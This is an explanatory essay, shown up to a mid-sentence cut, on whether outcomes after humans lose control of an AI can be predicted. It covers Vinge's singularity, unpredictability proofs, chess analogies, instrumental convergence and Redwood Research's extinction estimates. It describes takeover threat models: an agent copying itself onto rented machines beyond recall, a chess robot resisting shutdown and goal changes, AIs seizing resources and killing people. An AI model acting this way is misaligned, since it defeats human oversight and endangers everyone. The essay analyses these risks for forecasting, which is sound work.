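# Predicting what an AI would do after humans lose control of it, and whether probabilities still mean anything there

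## The question and the terms it needs

In writing about artificial intelligence, loss of control means a situation in which an AI system acts outside anyone's effective control and people have little or no prospect of regaining it. Researchers and forecasters have published probabilities for that event, and some have also published probabilities for what would follow, including human extinction. A separate objection to these later estimates is that they have no basis, because nobody has ever observed such an aftermath and the AI system may be more intelligent than any person and have unknown aims. Whether the aftermath can be predicted matters in practice because how much it is worth spending to prevent loss of control depends partly on how bad the aftermath would be.

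Some of the disagreement comes from people giving one name to several different events.

### Loss of control and what may follow it

This report uses *loss of control* as Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define it in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*: an AI system acts outside effective human or automated control, and regaining control is very hard or impossible. Automated control is software that halts a system without waiting for a person. Suppose a firm's software agent copies itself onto rented machines in a dozen countries and keeps working towards some purpose of its own, and the firm cannot find all the copies. The firm has lost control of the agent, even if the agent has nothing but some stolen computing time and never becomes more than an expensive nuisance.

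The *threshold* is the point after which nobody can regain control. Suppose that on Monday the agent's copies are on three machines and the hosting company could switch them off, but by Friday there are thousands, on machines whose owners know nothing about them. The agent crossed the threshold when the last chance to stop it passed, sometime between those days. If an engineer had spotted the first copy on Monday evening and wiped the machine, the firm would have had a lapse, and the agent would not have crossed the threshold. Because the definition of loss of control includes the words "very hard or impossible", it also covers cases where people have lost control but could still regain it with great difficulty. Those cases have not crossed the threshold either.

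In *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, also classify loss-of-control events, using two scales: how severe an event is and how hard it is to stop. They placed twelve scenarios from the literature on these scales. "Deviation" does some harm and is fairly easy to contain, so it corresponds to the lapse. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible; their example is human extinction.

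A crossing can be sudden or gradual. The agent that spreads in a week is a fairly sudden case. In a gradual one, companies and ministries hand over purchasing, then logistics, then policing, because the software does each job better and they can still take it back. Twenty years later, nobody knows how to do these jobs without the software or can say in which year it became too late to take them back. Huang and colleagues point out that loss of control is fully observable only after the event, and in the gradual case people might not notice for a long while even then. But a gradual crossing would give forecasters years to observe systems much like the ones that end up beyond control, while a sudden one might give them almost no time.

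*Takeover* is a loss of control in which AIs end up with effectively all power. The agent on its rented machines would have to control armies, power grids and governments to count as having taken over. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, an essay from Redwood Research, a group that works on containing AI systems that can't be trusted, uses a slightly narrower definition. It covers misaligned AIs, meaning systems that go badly against their developers' intentions, and excludes AIs that gain power through deals with people and largely keep those deals.

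*Disempowerment* means that people survive but no longer decide what happens to them or to the world. For example, AI systems might feed, house and entertain a population whose elections change nothing. *Extinction* means that every human being is dead. If an AI released a pandemic that left a million survivors on remote islands, that would not be extinction. Redwood Research counts an outcome as extinction only if everyone is dead within 300 years of the takeover and because of it. It does not count people who freely chose to have their minds copied into computers as dead.

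The difference between the last two terms has a large effect on the published figures. *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, a reply to the book it names, gives a single figure of 2.6% for the chance of misaligned AI "killing or disempowering everyone", so the chance of extinction alone could be anything from zero to 2.6%. Redwood Research separates the two and guesses that literal extinction is about 25% likely if a takeover happens, which leaves about 75% for outcomes where at least some people survive without power. Redwood describes its essay as low-effort notes on a very speculative topic, so the 25% is useful mainly as an example of the numbers in dispute.

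### Credence, conditional probability and expected value

A *credence* is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a number from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Someone who thinks rain tomorrow is 70% likely has a credence of 0.7 in rain and, if she is consistent, 0.3 in no rain. Her 0.7 measures how strongly she expects rain. She may well have based it on how often it rained on similar days, but it is not itself a frequency, because tomorrow happens only once.

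A *conditional probability* is the probability of one event given that another has happened. A pack of 52 cards holds four kings, so the probability of drawing a king is 4/52, about 0.08. If you learn only that the card is a picture card (a jack, queen or king), twelve cards remain possible and the probability rises to 4/12, about 0.33. This is written P(king | picture card), where the upright line means "given". The formula is P(A|B) = P(A and B) / P(B), provided that P(B) is above zero. Someone can give a conditional probability without predicting that the condition will come true, so a person can consistently think that loss of control is very unlikely and that, if it happened, it would very probably kill everyone.

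*Expected value* is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A ticket that pays £100 with probability 0.2, and otherwise nothing, has an expected value of £20, and a buyer who cares only about the average return should pay no more than that. The same calculation works for lives or years. It requires a probability for each outcome, so a dispute about whether some probability exists soon becomes a dispute about what to do.

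Now let L be loss of control and E be human extinction within some fixed period. Either L happens or it does not, so extinction can come about in two ways that never overlap, and their probabilities add:

P(E) = P(L) × P(E|L) + P(not L) × P(E|not L)

In an example with invented numbers, P(L) = 0.2, P(E|L) = 0.5 and P(E|not L) = 0.01. The route through loss of control contributes 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. Everything else that could end humanity, such as an engineered plague, contributes 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008. P(E) is therefore 0.108, or about 11%.

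The disputed term is P(E|L). People also argue about P(L), but they disagree over how capable the systems will become and how good the safeguards are. The sceptic claims that there is no such number as P(E|L). If that is right, then with the other figures unchanged, P(E) could lie anywhere from 0.008 (if loss of control never led to extinction) to 0.208 (if it always did). The width of that range is P(L), so the dispute matters little to someone who thinks loss of control almost impossible, but someone who thinks it fairly likely can say very little about extinction until the dispute is resolved.

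Redwood Research's 25% is conditional on takeover, but L also includes losses of control that never lead to takeover. If half of all losses of control led to takeover, and the other half never led to extinction, P(E|L) would be 0.5 × 0.25, or 12.5%.

The other caution is that changing the definition of L changes P(E|L), even if nobody has learned anything new about AI. If L means only "strict" loss of control, and extinction is what makes it strict, then P(E|L) = 1 by definition. Stix and colleagues quote a much broader definition, from a bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, which includes a system that "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming". Read literally, that happens every day, so P(L) is already 1 and P(E|L) is no higher than the chance of extinction from any cause. Official definitions also differ on whether control can be regained. Stix and colleagues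 read the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI as not implying that the loss is permanent, while the Singapore Consensus, an international statement of research priorities, uses the phrase "no clear path to regaining control". The sceptic's argument is about the part of L that lies beyond the threshold.

### The sceptical argument and where it comes from

The idea that prediction fails beyond a certain point is much older than present AI systems. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, published it in a short piece in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he calls the piece his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". Vinge wrote that once people create intelligences greater than their own, "the world will pass far beyond our understanding", a passage quoted in SF Dictionary's *Singularity* entry. He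 was partly complaining that science-fiction writers could no longer extrapolate realistically to an interstellar future, and that an author who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible.

Ten years later, at a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) made the case at length in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. The paper describes the arrival of superhuman intelligence as a point where "our models must be discarded", and reports that writers who tried to work out the future in detail had come to feel "an opaque wall across the future". He explained why most plainly in a 2001 interview, which SF Dictionary also excerpts, saying that the creative impetus would no longer come from humans, so what followed would be "in some sense unknowable".

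It is less clear how literally Vinge meant "unknowable". A collection of old predictions at Elon University quotes him as telling *Wired* in 1995 that things are "completely unknowable beyond that point". Three years later, the economist Robin Hanson gathered comments from invited critics for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* and then opened a two-week email debate. In that debate, Vinge (1998), in *Singularity*, made the milder claim that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". In the same message he ranked several scenarios by likelihood, as if he were betting, though he called it foolish to bet. Those scenarios mostly concern how superhuman intelligence would arrive, so he could rank them and still believe that what happens later is unknowable. The 1993 essay is harder to reconcile with that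 belief. After saying that the models fail, Vinge discusses the aftermath, names physical extinction as one possibility, and reasons from how people treat animals. "Less understandable" describes his reasoning much better than "completely unknowable" does.

The sceptical argument needs something close to the strong version. Set out for an AI beyond the threshold, it has six steps:

1. Nobody can predict the actions of an agent smarter than themselves.
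2. The AI's goals would be unknown.
3. The AI's behaviour under oversight does not show what it does without oversight.
4. So we have no idea what would happen.
5. A probability that someone gives without any basis means nothing.
6. A meaningless number cannot guide a decision.

Steps 1 to 3 are claims about AI, and evidence from real systems can bear on them. Step 4 is an inference from those claims, and probably the easiest place to make a mistake, since someone can not know an agent's moves, goals or unsupervised habits and still know something about where it will end up. Steps 5 and 6, if true, apply to any event without a track record, whether or not it involves AI. A person might grant that we have no idea what would happen and still reject both.

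Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, offers a proof of sorts for step 1. If a person could accurately predict every decision of a superintelligence, that person could make the same decisions and would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence. This is a contradiction, because a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who is pessimistic about the prospects for safe AI, adds that the result does not rule out statistical predictions that do better than chance. His argument therefore supports the sceptic's step 1 but not step 4. The proof also covers only agents smarter than people, and loss of control may not require one. Some of the definitions that Stix and colleagues collected assume superhuman intelligence, but the computer scientist Stuart Russell requires only a "sufficiently capable machine". A system of roughly human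 ability could be impossible to recall if it had enough copies in enough places, and people could still be able to understand it.

Those on the other side answer that people can often predict results even when they cannot predict actions, a combination called Vingean uncertainty, and that this still lets us say something about an AI beyond the threshold. They add that people must still make choices even if they refuse to name a probability. On this view, someone offered a bet at unknown odds has to accept or decline it, and either choice treats some probabilities as more credible than others. The following sections take the six steps in order, starting with the actions of a smarter agent.

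## Predicting the actions of a smarter agent and predicting its results

Step 1 of the sceptic's argument is true in the sense that nobody can predict every action of a smarter agent exactly. But "we have no idea what would happen" follows only if people also can't give better-than-chance probabilities for the agent's actions and can't tell where those actions lead. The published arguments for unpredictability are mostly arguments against exact prediction.

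### The proof by contradiction

Yampolskiy calls an intelligent system unpredictable if people cannot "precisely and consistently predict" its specific actions, even when they know its final goals. His proof, already given in outline, has four lines:

- (a) Suppose a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
- (b) That person can then make the same decisions as the superintelligence.
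- (c) Making the same decisions makes the person as smart as the superintelligence.
- (d) A superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so (c) is a contradiction and (a) must be false.

Line (a) leaves out the important word "all". If the best chess program in the world is in check and has only one legal move, a beginner can predict its move with certainty without being any better at chess. For (c) to follow, the person has to predict all of the decisions, or at least all the ones that take intelligence. The proof therefore rules out only a perfect record. Someone who correctly predicted 99 of a superintelligence's next 100 decisions would not be a counterexample, and the proof doesn't show whether the missed decision would be trivial or important.

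Line (b) depends on how the person makes the prediction. *Vinge's Principle*, a page in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, gives much the same result but requires that the domain be too complicated for perfect play and that the person predict "without machine aid". Noughts and crosses is too simple to qualify, since even a perfect player can only draw against a human who knows the basic strategies, as Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out. On machine aid, a reader commenting on the *Vinge's Principle* page objects that anyone could in principle work out the exact moves of Deep Blue, IBM's chess program, with pencil and paper, but grants that this would take an unfeasible amount of time. A laboratory can predict a system's actions more quickly by running a second copy on the same inputs. That would be little use after humans lost control, because nobody would know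 what inputs the escaped system was receiving, and it might have changed its own code. So (b) seems reasonable for an AI beyond the threshold, and the proof holds.

Yampolskiy allows that statistical prediction can do better than chance. He claims only that unpredictability limits its accuracy, and he expects the limit to be tightest for a superintelligence in an unfamiliar domain. He proposes measuring unpredictability by Bayesian surprise, which is how much an observation changes the observer's beliefs, and suggests as a rule of thumb that the surprise grows in proportion to the gap in intelligence. He gives no data for the rule, but if it holds, an AI slightly smarter than its forecasters would be only slightly harder to forecast than a clever person.

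Yampolskiy concludes that unpredictability makes "100% safe AI" impossible, because a single unforeseen decision is enough to break a guarantee of safety. For a similar reason, his *On Controllability of AI* (2020) studies the likely worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because anyone who could control that could also control the easier cases. Studying the worst case is a sensible way to test a guarantee, but a forecaster has to weigh the bad cases against the others by how likely each is, and a proof about the worst case doesn't establish those likelihoods.

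### Limits from computability and from chaos

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) presents what looks like a harder barrier, because it is mathematical and applies however smart the forecaster is. The paper starts from the halting problem. Some computer programs finish and others run forever, and in the 1930s Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently showed that no general procedure can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will finish.

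Alfonseca and colleagues show that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program and input, whether running the program would harm people. If such a checker existed, we could use it to find out whether any program T halts. We would write a new program that first runs T, sealed off from the world, and then does something harmful. The new program reaches the harmful part only if T halts, so the checker would answer "harmful" if T halts and "harmless" if T runs forever. This would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

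The theorem is sound, but it is about all programs at once. To apply it to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that the machine can simulate any program and takes the state of the world as its input, so that checking the machine would mean checking every program. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), disputes the move from arbitrary programs to a particular one. Pythagoras' theorem has a proof, even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Likewise, a program that prints one sentence and stops is entirely predictable. CSER adds that engineers could build an AI so that it does not run arbitrary subroutines, though this may be little help after loss of control, when the design has already failed. The logical point, that a particular program can be predictable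 even if programs in general are not, does not depend on good design. Turing observed that a person with paper, pencil and rubber is in effect a universal machine, able to carry out any program, yet we can still make good forecasts of what particular people will do.

The theorem also falls short of the sceptic's conclusion because it rules out only a checker that is right every time, and assigning a probability doesn't require that. Alfonseca and colleagues describe about 40 tiny programs that, when the paper was written, researchers believed would run for ever, although nobody had proved it. The researchers had no general method guaranteed to settle the question, so they based their beliefs on what they had seen of those programs. Someone who gives a 0.7 probability of harm from a particular AI is in the same position, although with much messier evidence. CSER concedes that the consequences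 of complex programs can be very hard to predict in practice, and I think any forecaster would have to agree.

Chaos is a different kind of limit because it applies to the AI as well as to the people trying to forecast it. In a chaotic system, a small uncertainty about the present grows exponentially. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, use the weather as their main example. Weather simulations are fairly good for a few days, but after about ten days they do worse than the historical averages for the place. More intelligence or better instruments help only a little. If the error doubles every day, measuring a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by about ten days (2¹⁰ = 1,024), and measuring a million times more precisely extends it by about twenty.

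But a forecaster who can't predict whether it will rain on a particular day next March can still use how often it rained in past Marches as the probability. Heninger and Johnson say that for relatively simple chaotic systems, the statistics are often predictable even when the details are not. They also describe systems whose statistics change unpredictably over time, and others that can settle into quite different patterns depending on how they start. The world after humans lose control of an AI could well be like that. Averages from human history would then be a poor guide, and any probability would have to rest more on judgement. Chaos would be a reason to move that probability away from 0 and 1, but not a reason to withhold it.

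Chaos also limits the AI's foresight, which affects how likely the AI is to get its way. In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, Barak and Edelman argue that the real world is too chaotic for long, intricate strategies to work well, so an AI's advantage would be much smaller in running a company or a country than in engineering. They wrote when GPT-3 was a leading example of AI, and they left open whether AI that plans over years would exist, granting it for the sake of argument, but their point about chaos doesn't depend on the date. However, an agent can often reach a result without forecasting very far if it can correct its course. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees without a forecast of tomorrow's weather. Chaos is a bigger obstacle where an early mistake is irreversible, as a failed bid for power might be.

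### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

People can sometimes predict the result of an agent's actions without being able to predict the actions themselves. Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 to 2.5 in 1997, according to the lecture slides *Chess and Informatics*. Its programmers could not have predicted its next move, or they could have played as well as it did, but they did know that it would try to win. Arbital's page *Vingean uncertainty* uses an imaginary opponent called RandomBlue to explain this combination of unpredictable actions and a predictable result.

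Suppose you are playing Deep Blue, and before each of its moves you assign a probability to every legal move. If there are 20 and you have no idea which is best, you can give each 5%. These forecasts are perfectly calibrated, because exactly one of the 20 moves always happens, so events you call 5% likely happen 5% of the time. Now suppose a second player, RandomBlue, chooses its moves at random according to your probabilities. In every position, your forecast of its next move is the same as your forecast of Deep Blue's. But you expect to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue, since it moves at random.

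This is consistent, even though a game of chess consists only of moves, as a smaller case shows. Suppose a position has two possible moves, A and B. One keeps a winning position and the other throws it away, but you cannot tell which is which, so you give each a probability of 0.5. Deep Blue can calculate far enough to find the winning move and plays it, while RandomBlue is equally likely to play either.

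| | Deep Blue | RandomBlue |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that it plays A | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability that it plays A and A is the winning move | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Probability that it plays the winning move | 1 | 0.5 |
| Probability that it still has the win after ten such positions | 1 | about 0.001 |

Your list of moves contains only the information in the top row. The other rows depend on whether the player tends to choose better moves, as Deep Blue does and RandomBlue doesn't. You know this even though you can't use it to predict which move either player will make.

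Arbital attributes the gap to a lack of logical omniscience, which means people do not know everything that follows from what they already know. You know the rules of chess, and they determine whether A or B wins, but you can't do the calculation. If you could, you would assign a probability of 1 to the winning move, RandomBlue would draw it from your list every time, and the two players would be the same.

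The difference also shows up when a move surprises you. Suppose Deep Blue plays a move you gave a 1% chance. You conclude that the move is probably better than it looked and that you are in more trouble than you thought. If RandomBlue plays the same move, you conclude that its random selection landed on one of the poor moves near the bottom of your list, and you become more hopeful about winning. You revise your forecast of the game in opposite directions, even though the move and the probability you gave it are the same.

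How confident should you be in the result? For chess there is a formula. An Elo rating is a number that summarises a player's past results, and if one player's rating is D points higher than the other's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0. For equal players D is 0 and E is 0.5. For a gap of 800 points, 10^(−800/400) is 10^(−2), or 0.01, so E = 1/1.01, which is about 0.99. Over 100 games the stronger player should score about 99 points, for instance from 98 wins and 2 draws. So a weak player can consistently give 0.05 to each of the opponent's 20 possible moves and expect the opponent to take 0.99 of the point.

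People can do better than the 5% guess, which is about the least informative forecast possible. The slides *Scoping the Mind With Turing's Chess Machine* describe a statistical model that gives each move a probability, based on the player's Elo rating and how the move's value compares with the values of the other moves. This is the kind of better-than-random prediction that Yampolskiy allows. But the values come from a computer, and *Four Data Science Curveballs* describes chess programs as now "vastly stronger than all human players". The model therefore predicts a human's moves using a stronger player's evaluations, which someone forecasting a superintelligence would not have.

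### How much of the chess case carries over

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares apply this reasoning to superintelligence in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that they could not predict the moves of Stockfish 17, a modern chess program, but could easily predict that it would beat them. They argue that as AIs get smarter, their actions become harder to predict, but it becomes easier to predict that they will reach "whatever destination they were steering toward".

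The chess example refutes the claim that nothing about a smarter agent is predictable, since one clear case is enough. How useful it is for forecasting what follows loss of control depends on how much that situation resembles chess. Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told *Quanta Magazine*, "Games are a very, very unusual thing" (reprinted in Mind Matters, 2021).

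Yudkowsky himself says that predicting a smarter agent's results requires knowing its goal. In *Belief in Intelligence*, on Read the Sequences, he imagines a friend driving him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict any of the turns, but he is confident of arriving because he knows the friend wants him to catch his flight and believes the friend plans well enough and knows the city. If he didn't know where the friend was going, he could still correctly predict that the friend would get there, but this would be nearly useless because it wouldn't tell him where he would end up.

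After losing control of an AI, people would not know its goal. Predicting that it will achieve that goal would therefore exclude hardly any outcomes, whereas predicting that Stockfish will win a chess game excludes an enormous number of final positions. Arbital suggests inferring an agent's goal from the results it has repeatedly brought about, which would work if its earlier behaviour was a fair sample. Nick Bostrom, in a comment on Vinge that Yampolskiy quotes, argues that people will influence the values of the first superintelligence, so a fairly small number of hypotheses might cover the likely outcomes. His argument is much weaker for an AI that has escaped its makers' control, since their influence may be what failed. Instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals would seek many of the same means, might allow some predictions without any knowledge of the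 goal.

Chess players know all the legal moves and can see all the pieces, but people facing an AI beyond the threshold would know only some of the rules. The AI would still have to obey physics, and Michael Nielsen argues that this alone lets forecasters exclude some futures. However smart it was, it could not turn lead into gold with ordinary chemistry. Human psychology and computer security are much less well understood, so an AI might have options there that nobody has thought of. Arbital compares this to showing an air conditioner's design to someone in the 11th century, who would not see that it could cool a house because they would not know the facts that make it work. Unknown options make it harder to list what an AI might do, but on the whole they also make it more likely to succeed, because people can't defend against a move they can't imagine. Hidden information makes the AI less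 likely to succeed, because even a very strong player sometimes loses when it has to guess.

Chess games also end in a win, a draw or a loss, and both players agree which. Loss of control would have no such agreed end, so forecasters have to choose one, as Redwood Research did when it counted only deaths within 300 years of a takeover. Some questions about the outcome are very clear, such as whether every human is dead by a certain date, but it is much harder to score whether people still decide what happens to them.

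The 0.99 comes from a track record, and the Elo formula is only as reliable as the games behind the ratings. Nobody has watched even one AI system pass the threshold and then seen what came next. Existing records show what AI systems can do while people still have control, which might support an estimate of skill. If people had tried hard to stop a system and failed, that would add some evidence, because the system would have won at least one contest against them. A gradual handover would add much less, because people might not have resisted. The rating gap could also be a lot smaller than 800 points. Barak and Edelman expect people to have AI tools of their own, so the relevant gap is between the uncontrolled AI and everybody else with their tools.

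Even if the gap in skill were very large, the chess comparison would help with only part of the question. You can predict from Stockfish's strength that it will win, but in a takeover the AI has already won, and people want to know what it will do with them. In the earlier example, half of all losses of control led to takeover and the rest never led to extinction, so Redwood's guess of a 25% chance of extinction after takeover made extinction 12.5% likely after loss of control. If confidence in the AI's skill raised the chance of takeover to 99%, the chance of extinction would be about 25%. With no view on what the AI would want, it could be anywhere from 0 to 99%.

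## What an AI with unknown goals would do to people after a takeover

Step 2 of the sceptic's argument is that nobody would know the AI's goals. This is probably true of an AI that has escaped human control, but it prevents a forecast only if different goals would lead to different behaviour. Suppose you think an AI wants either to make paperclips, to calculate digits of pi or to count grains of sand, and you have no idea which. If each goal would lead it to seek more electricity with probability 0.9, then the probability that it seeks more electricity is 0.9, whatever probabilities you give to the three goals. The general rule is a sum over all the possible goals:

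P(behaviour) = sum of P(goal) × P(behaviour | goal)

If an AI would be about equally likely to behave a certain way whatever its goal, we can estimate the probability of that behaviour without knowing the goal. If some goals would certainly lead to the behaviour and others certainly would not, its probability depends entirely on how likely each goal is. Seeking resources may be close to the first case. Killing everyone is much closer to the second, which is the main reason estimates of the probability of extinction after a takeover range from about 25% to nearly 100%.

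### Predicting means without knowing ends

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, gave an early version of the argument for instrumental convergence. He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. In a talk on the paper, published as a transcript (Omohundro 2009, *AGI-08 Talk*), he gave the example of a robot that only wants to play chess. Nobody gave it a wish to survive or to gain resources, but its goal gives it reasons to do both. If someone turns it off, it plays no more chess, so it has a reason to stop them. With more energy and computing time it could play better, so it has a reason to take them, and nothing in its goal makes it care who gets hurt. It also has a reason to stop anyone from changing its goal, because a robot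 that preferred draughts would play less chess.

Bostrom (2012) named the idea in *The Superintelligent Will* and stated it more cautiously. He argues that some means would help an agent achieve its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He discusses five: staying in existence, keeping the same final goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources.

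Bostrom lists three ways to predict what a superintelligence would want. You can assume its designers gave it the goal they intended, but people would doubt that after losing control of it. If someone built it by copying a human brain, you can expect it to inherit human motives. Present language models inherit much more loosely, by learning from human writing. Or you can work out what would be useful to it whatever it wanted. This method needs almost no knowledge of the goal, and Bostrom argues that it works better for smarter agents because they are more likely to notice what would help them.

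Even an AI with a modest goal might keep acquiring resources. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it can use more resources to check the count again and again, and it has no reason to stop if nothing else matters to it. Similarly, an agent that cared only about its home planet could use material from elsewhere to defend it. Bostrom applies this mainly to a superintelligence with no serious rivals and technology that makes expansion easy, which is roughly the position of an AI after a takeover. He says agents without such technology, or with equally powerful competitors, may not find expansion worthwhile.

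He also says that the thesis doesn't predict the specific actions an agent would take, which matches the chess analogy. The thesis does support a forecast that the AI would want the land, energy and matter that people use. Bostrom adds in a footnote that human beings might be threats to an AI and "certainly constitute physical resources". Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, concluded that most goals would put a superintelligence at odds with people, because it would not automatically acquire compassion or a sense of fairness. But an AI with a reason to take what people use would not necessarily kill them all, because it might have some other reason to spare them, and sparing them might require very little of its resources.

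### AIs that do not fit the argument

An AI might not have consistent goals. Omohundro argues that an intelligent system would make its preferences consistent because inconsistent ones waste resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will keep paying for tickets without ending up anywhere better. A system that can rewrite itself would notice and remove this weakness. Bostrom is less sure about the equivalent argument for beliefs. He points out that an agent with inconsistent probabilities saves effort by not correcting them, and loses little if it doesn't expect to meet a clever bookmaker. The same is probably true of preferences, so high intelligence may not require perfectly consistent goals.

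An AI might also care only about the near future, and then it would have no use for a power station that takes five years to build. Or it might have one of the unusual goals listed in LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives*, such as using as few resources as possible. If there were many AIs, though, people would not be protected just because some of them had no interest in growth. The ones that wanted to expand would do so unless the others stopped them.

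These are good objections to a claim about all advanced AI, but weaker objections to a claim about an AI that has taken over. An AI whose aims changed every hour, or never extended beyond next week, would find it hard to seize effectively all power and would have little reason to try. A takeover would therefore be evidence that the AI had consistent, long-term goals. A gradual takeover would be weaker evidence, because an AI doesn't need a long-term plan to receive power that people hand to it.

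By the same reasoning, a takeover should lower your estimate of how much the AI cares about what people want, because an AI that cared a great deal would be less likely to take power from them. The estimate need not fall to zero, since many human conquerors have taken a country from its inhabitants without wanting to kill them all.

### Greenblatt's estimate, step by step

The 25% chance of extinction comes from a Redwood Research essay that Ryan Greenblatt published in September 2025. His definition of takeover also excludes AIs that some group of humans controls. His definition of death is broader than the medical one. He counts someone as dead if an AI rewires their brain so heavily that they become a different person, or if it copies their mind into a computer and they would object to this even after thinking it over.

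Greenblatt considers three ways in which a takeover could kill very large numbers of people:

- The AIs kill people during the takeover, because this helps them win power or keep it.
- The AIs expand their industry afterwards, and the side effects kill people. They might boil the oceans with waste heat or take the planet apart for materials.
- The AIs want people dead, or want to do something to them that amounts to killing them, perhaps because training left them with strange preferences about humans.

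Like the pessimists, he expects that industrial expansion would kill everyone if AIs had all the power and no reason at all to keep people alive. He disagrees with them about how strong a reason the AIs would need to save people. The AIs would have to build shelters and move everyone into them, which he thinks would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and very likely by less than a year.

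Starting a year late would barely reduce how much space an AI could colonise. If a sphere of colonised space grows at a steady speed for ten billion years, a one-year delay makes its final radius smaller by one part in ten billion and its volume by about three parts in ten billion. This fits Greenblatt's estimate that sparing people would probably take well under a billionth of the AIs' eventual resources. A billionth of a million pounds is a tenth of a penny. Sparing the Earth itself would take somewhat more, so an AI with only a tiny motive to spare people might keep them alive in shelters on a ruined planet.

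The AI could keep people alive because of its own preferences, or because other beings offer it something in return. Greenblatt considers trade with aliens that the AI might eventually meet, and acausal trade, a bargain between parties that can't communicate. In acausal trade, each party does what the other would want because it predicts that the other will do the same in return.

He then puts numbers on all this. He thinks the AIs are about 85% likely to have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and that there is about a 20% chance that a small motive would not be enough. They might be so impatient that a month's delay is expensive to them, or they might be racing one another, or they might simply never get round to it, as human organisations often don't with very minor priorities. The chance that a motive exists and is enough is then

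0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68

which he rounds to 70%. He also gives a 30% chance that the AIs have a much larger motive, worth more than a thousandth of their resources, and this leads him to cut the 20% to 15%. The product becomes 0.85 × 0.85, or about 0.72. He adds a little more for AIs that don't want to expand quickly, and ends with about a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a large fraction of people and a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

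Greenblatt doesn't explain how he gets from 25% to 15%. But 15% is also his probability that the AIs have no motive to spare people (100% minus 85%), and those are the cases in which he expects everyone to die. In the other 10%, the AIs have some motive to spare people, but not enough to save most of them.

The other two routes add less to the risk. He gives a 4% chance of extinction from AIs that want people dead and, if the expansion does not cause extinction, a 5% chance that the takeover itself does. If the three chances are independent, humanity survives all of them with probability 0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95, or about 0.775. The probability of extinction is then about 22.5%, which he calls roughly 25%.

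For expected deaths, he guesses that if humanity survives, about 35% of people still die. The total is

0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 35% ≈ 51%

which he gives as about 50%. This is an average over very different outcomes, and he is not predicting that half of humanity will die.

| Input to Redwood Research's estimate | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Share of resources needed to keep people alive | Under a billionth | Rough physical reasoning |
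| AIs have at least a small motive to spare people | 85% | Guess |
| A small motive is not enough | 20%, later 15% | Guess, with reasons |
| AIs have a large motive to spare people | 30% | Guess |
| Industrial expansion kills everyone | 15% | Judgement from the rows above |
| AIs that want people dead kill everyone | 4% | Guess |
| The takeover itself kills everyone | 5% | Guess, partly from human coups |
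| Extinction by any route | About 25% | Arithmetic, rounded up |
| Expected share of people who die | About 50% | Arithmetic, using the 35% above |

The arithmetic is sound, but as Greenblatt himself says, all the inputs are guesses except how much the AI would give up by sparing people. The result can't be more accurate than those guesses, but the calculation shows which inputs matter most.

### How much a small motive is worth

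The 85% drew the most disagreement in the discussion under Redwood Research's essay. One reader objected that an AI could care slightly about people without giving them even a small share of its resources. If you value a peach at $5 and an apple at $0.05, you buy peaches every time rather than spending 1% of your fruit budget on apples. In the same way, an AI might prefer a universe with people in it to an otherwise identical one without them, and still let them die if saving them meant giving up a single galaxy that it could use for something it valued more, even if that galaxy was only a billionth of what it owned.

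Greenblatt replied that by a small motive he means one strong enough that the AI would give up about a billionth of its resources. This answers the objection about apples, but only by narrowing what the 85% refers to. An AI that would save people only if doing so used none of its resources no longer counts as having a small motive, so someone who expects most AI preferences to work like the fruit buyer's should give a figure much lower than 85%.

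Greenblatt thinks the kind of caring he has in mind is fairly natural. He says that even people who try to maximise the total good probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy. Critics replied that humans are a single example and that AIs develop differently. The comparison with humans has some basis, because AIs learn from a lot of human writing, much of it about treating other people decently. But an AI can learn what people consider decent without caring about it, and a takeover would be evidence that whatever the AI did learn to care about was not enough to stop it from taking over.

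In a later comment, Greenblatt split the 85% into two parts. He put the chance that AIs care enough for their own reasons at about 35%, although in another reply he gave roughly 50%. He put the chance that trade would give them a sufficient reason at about 75%, provided that the AIs care about acausal trade and that nobody pays them more for some other outcome. If the two were independent, the chance of at least one would be

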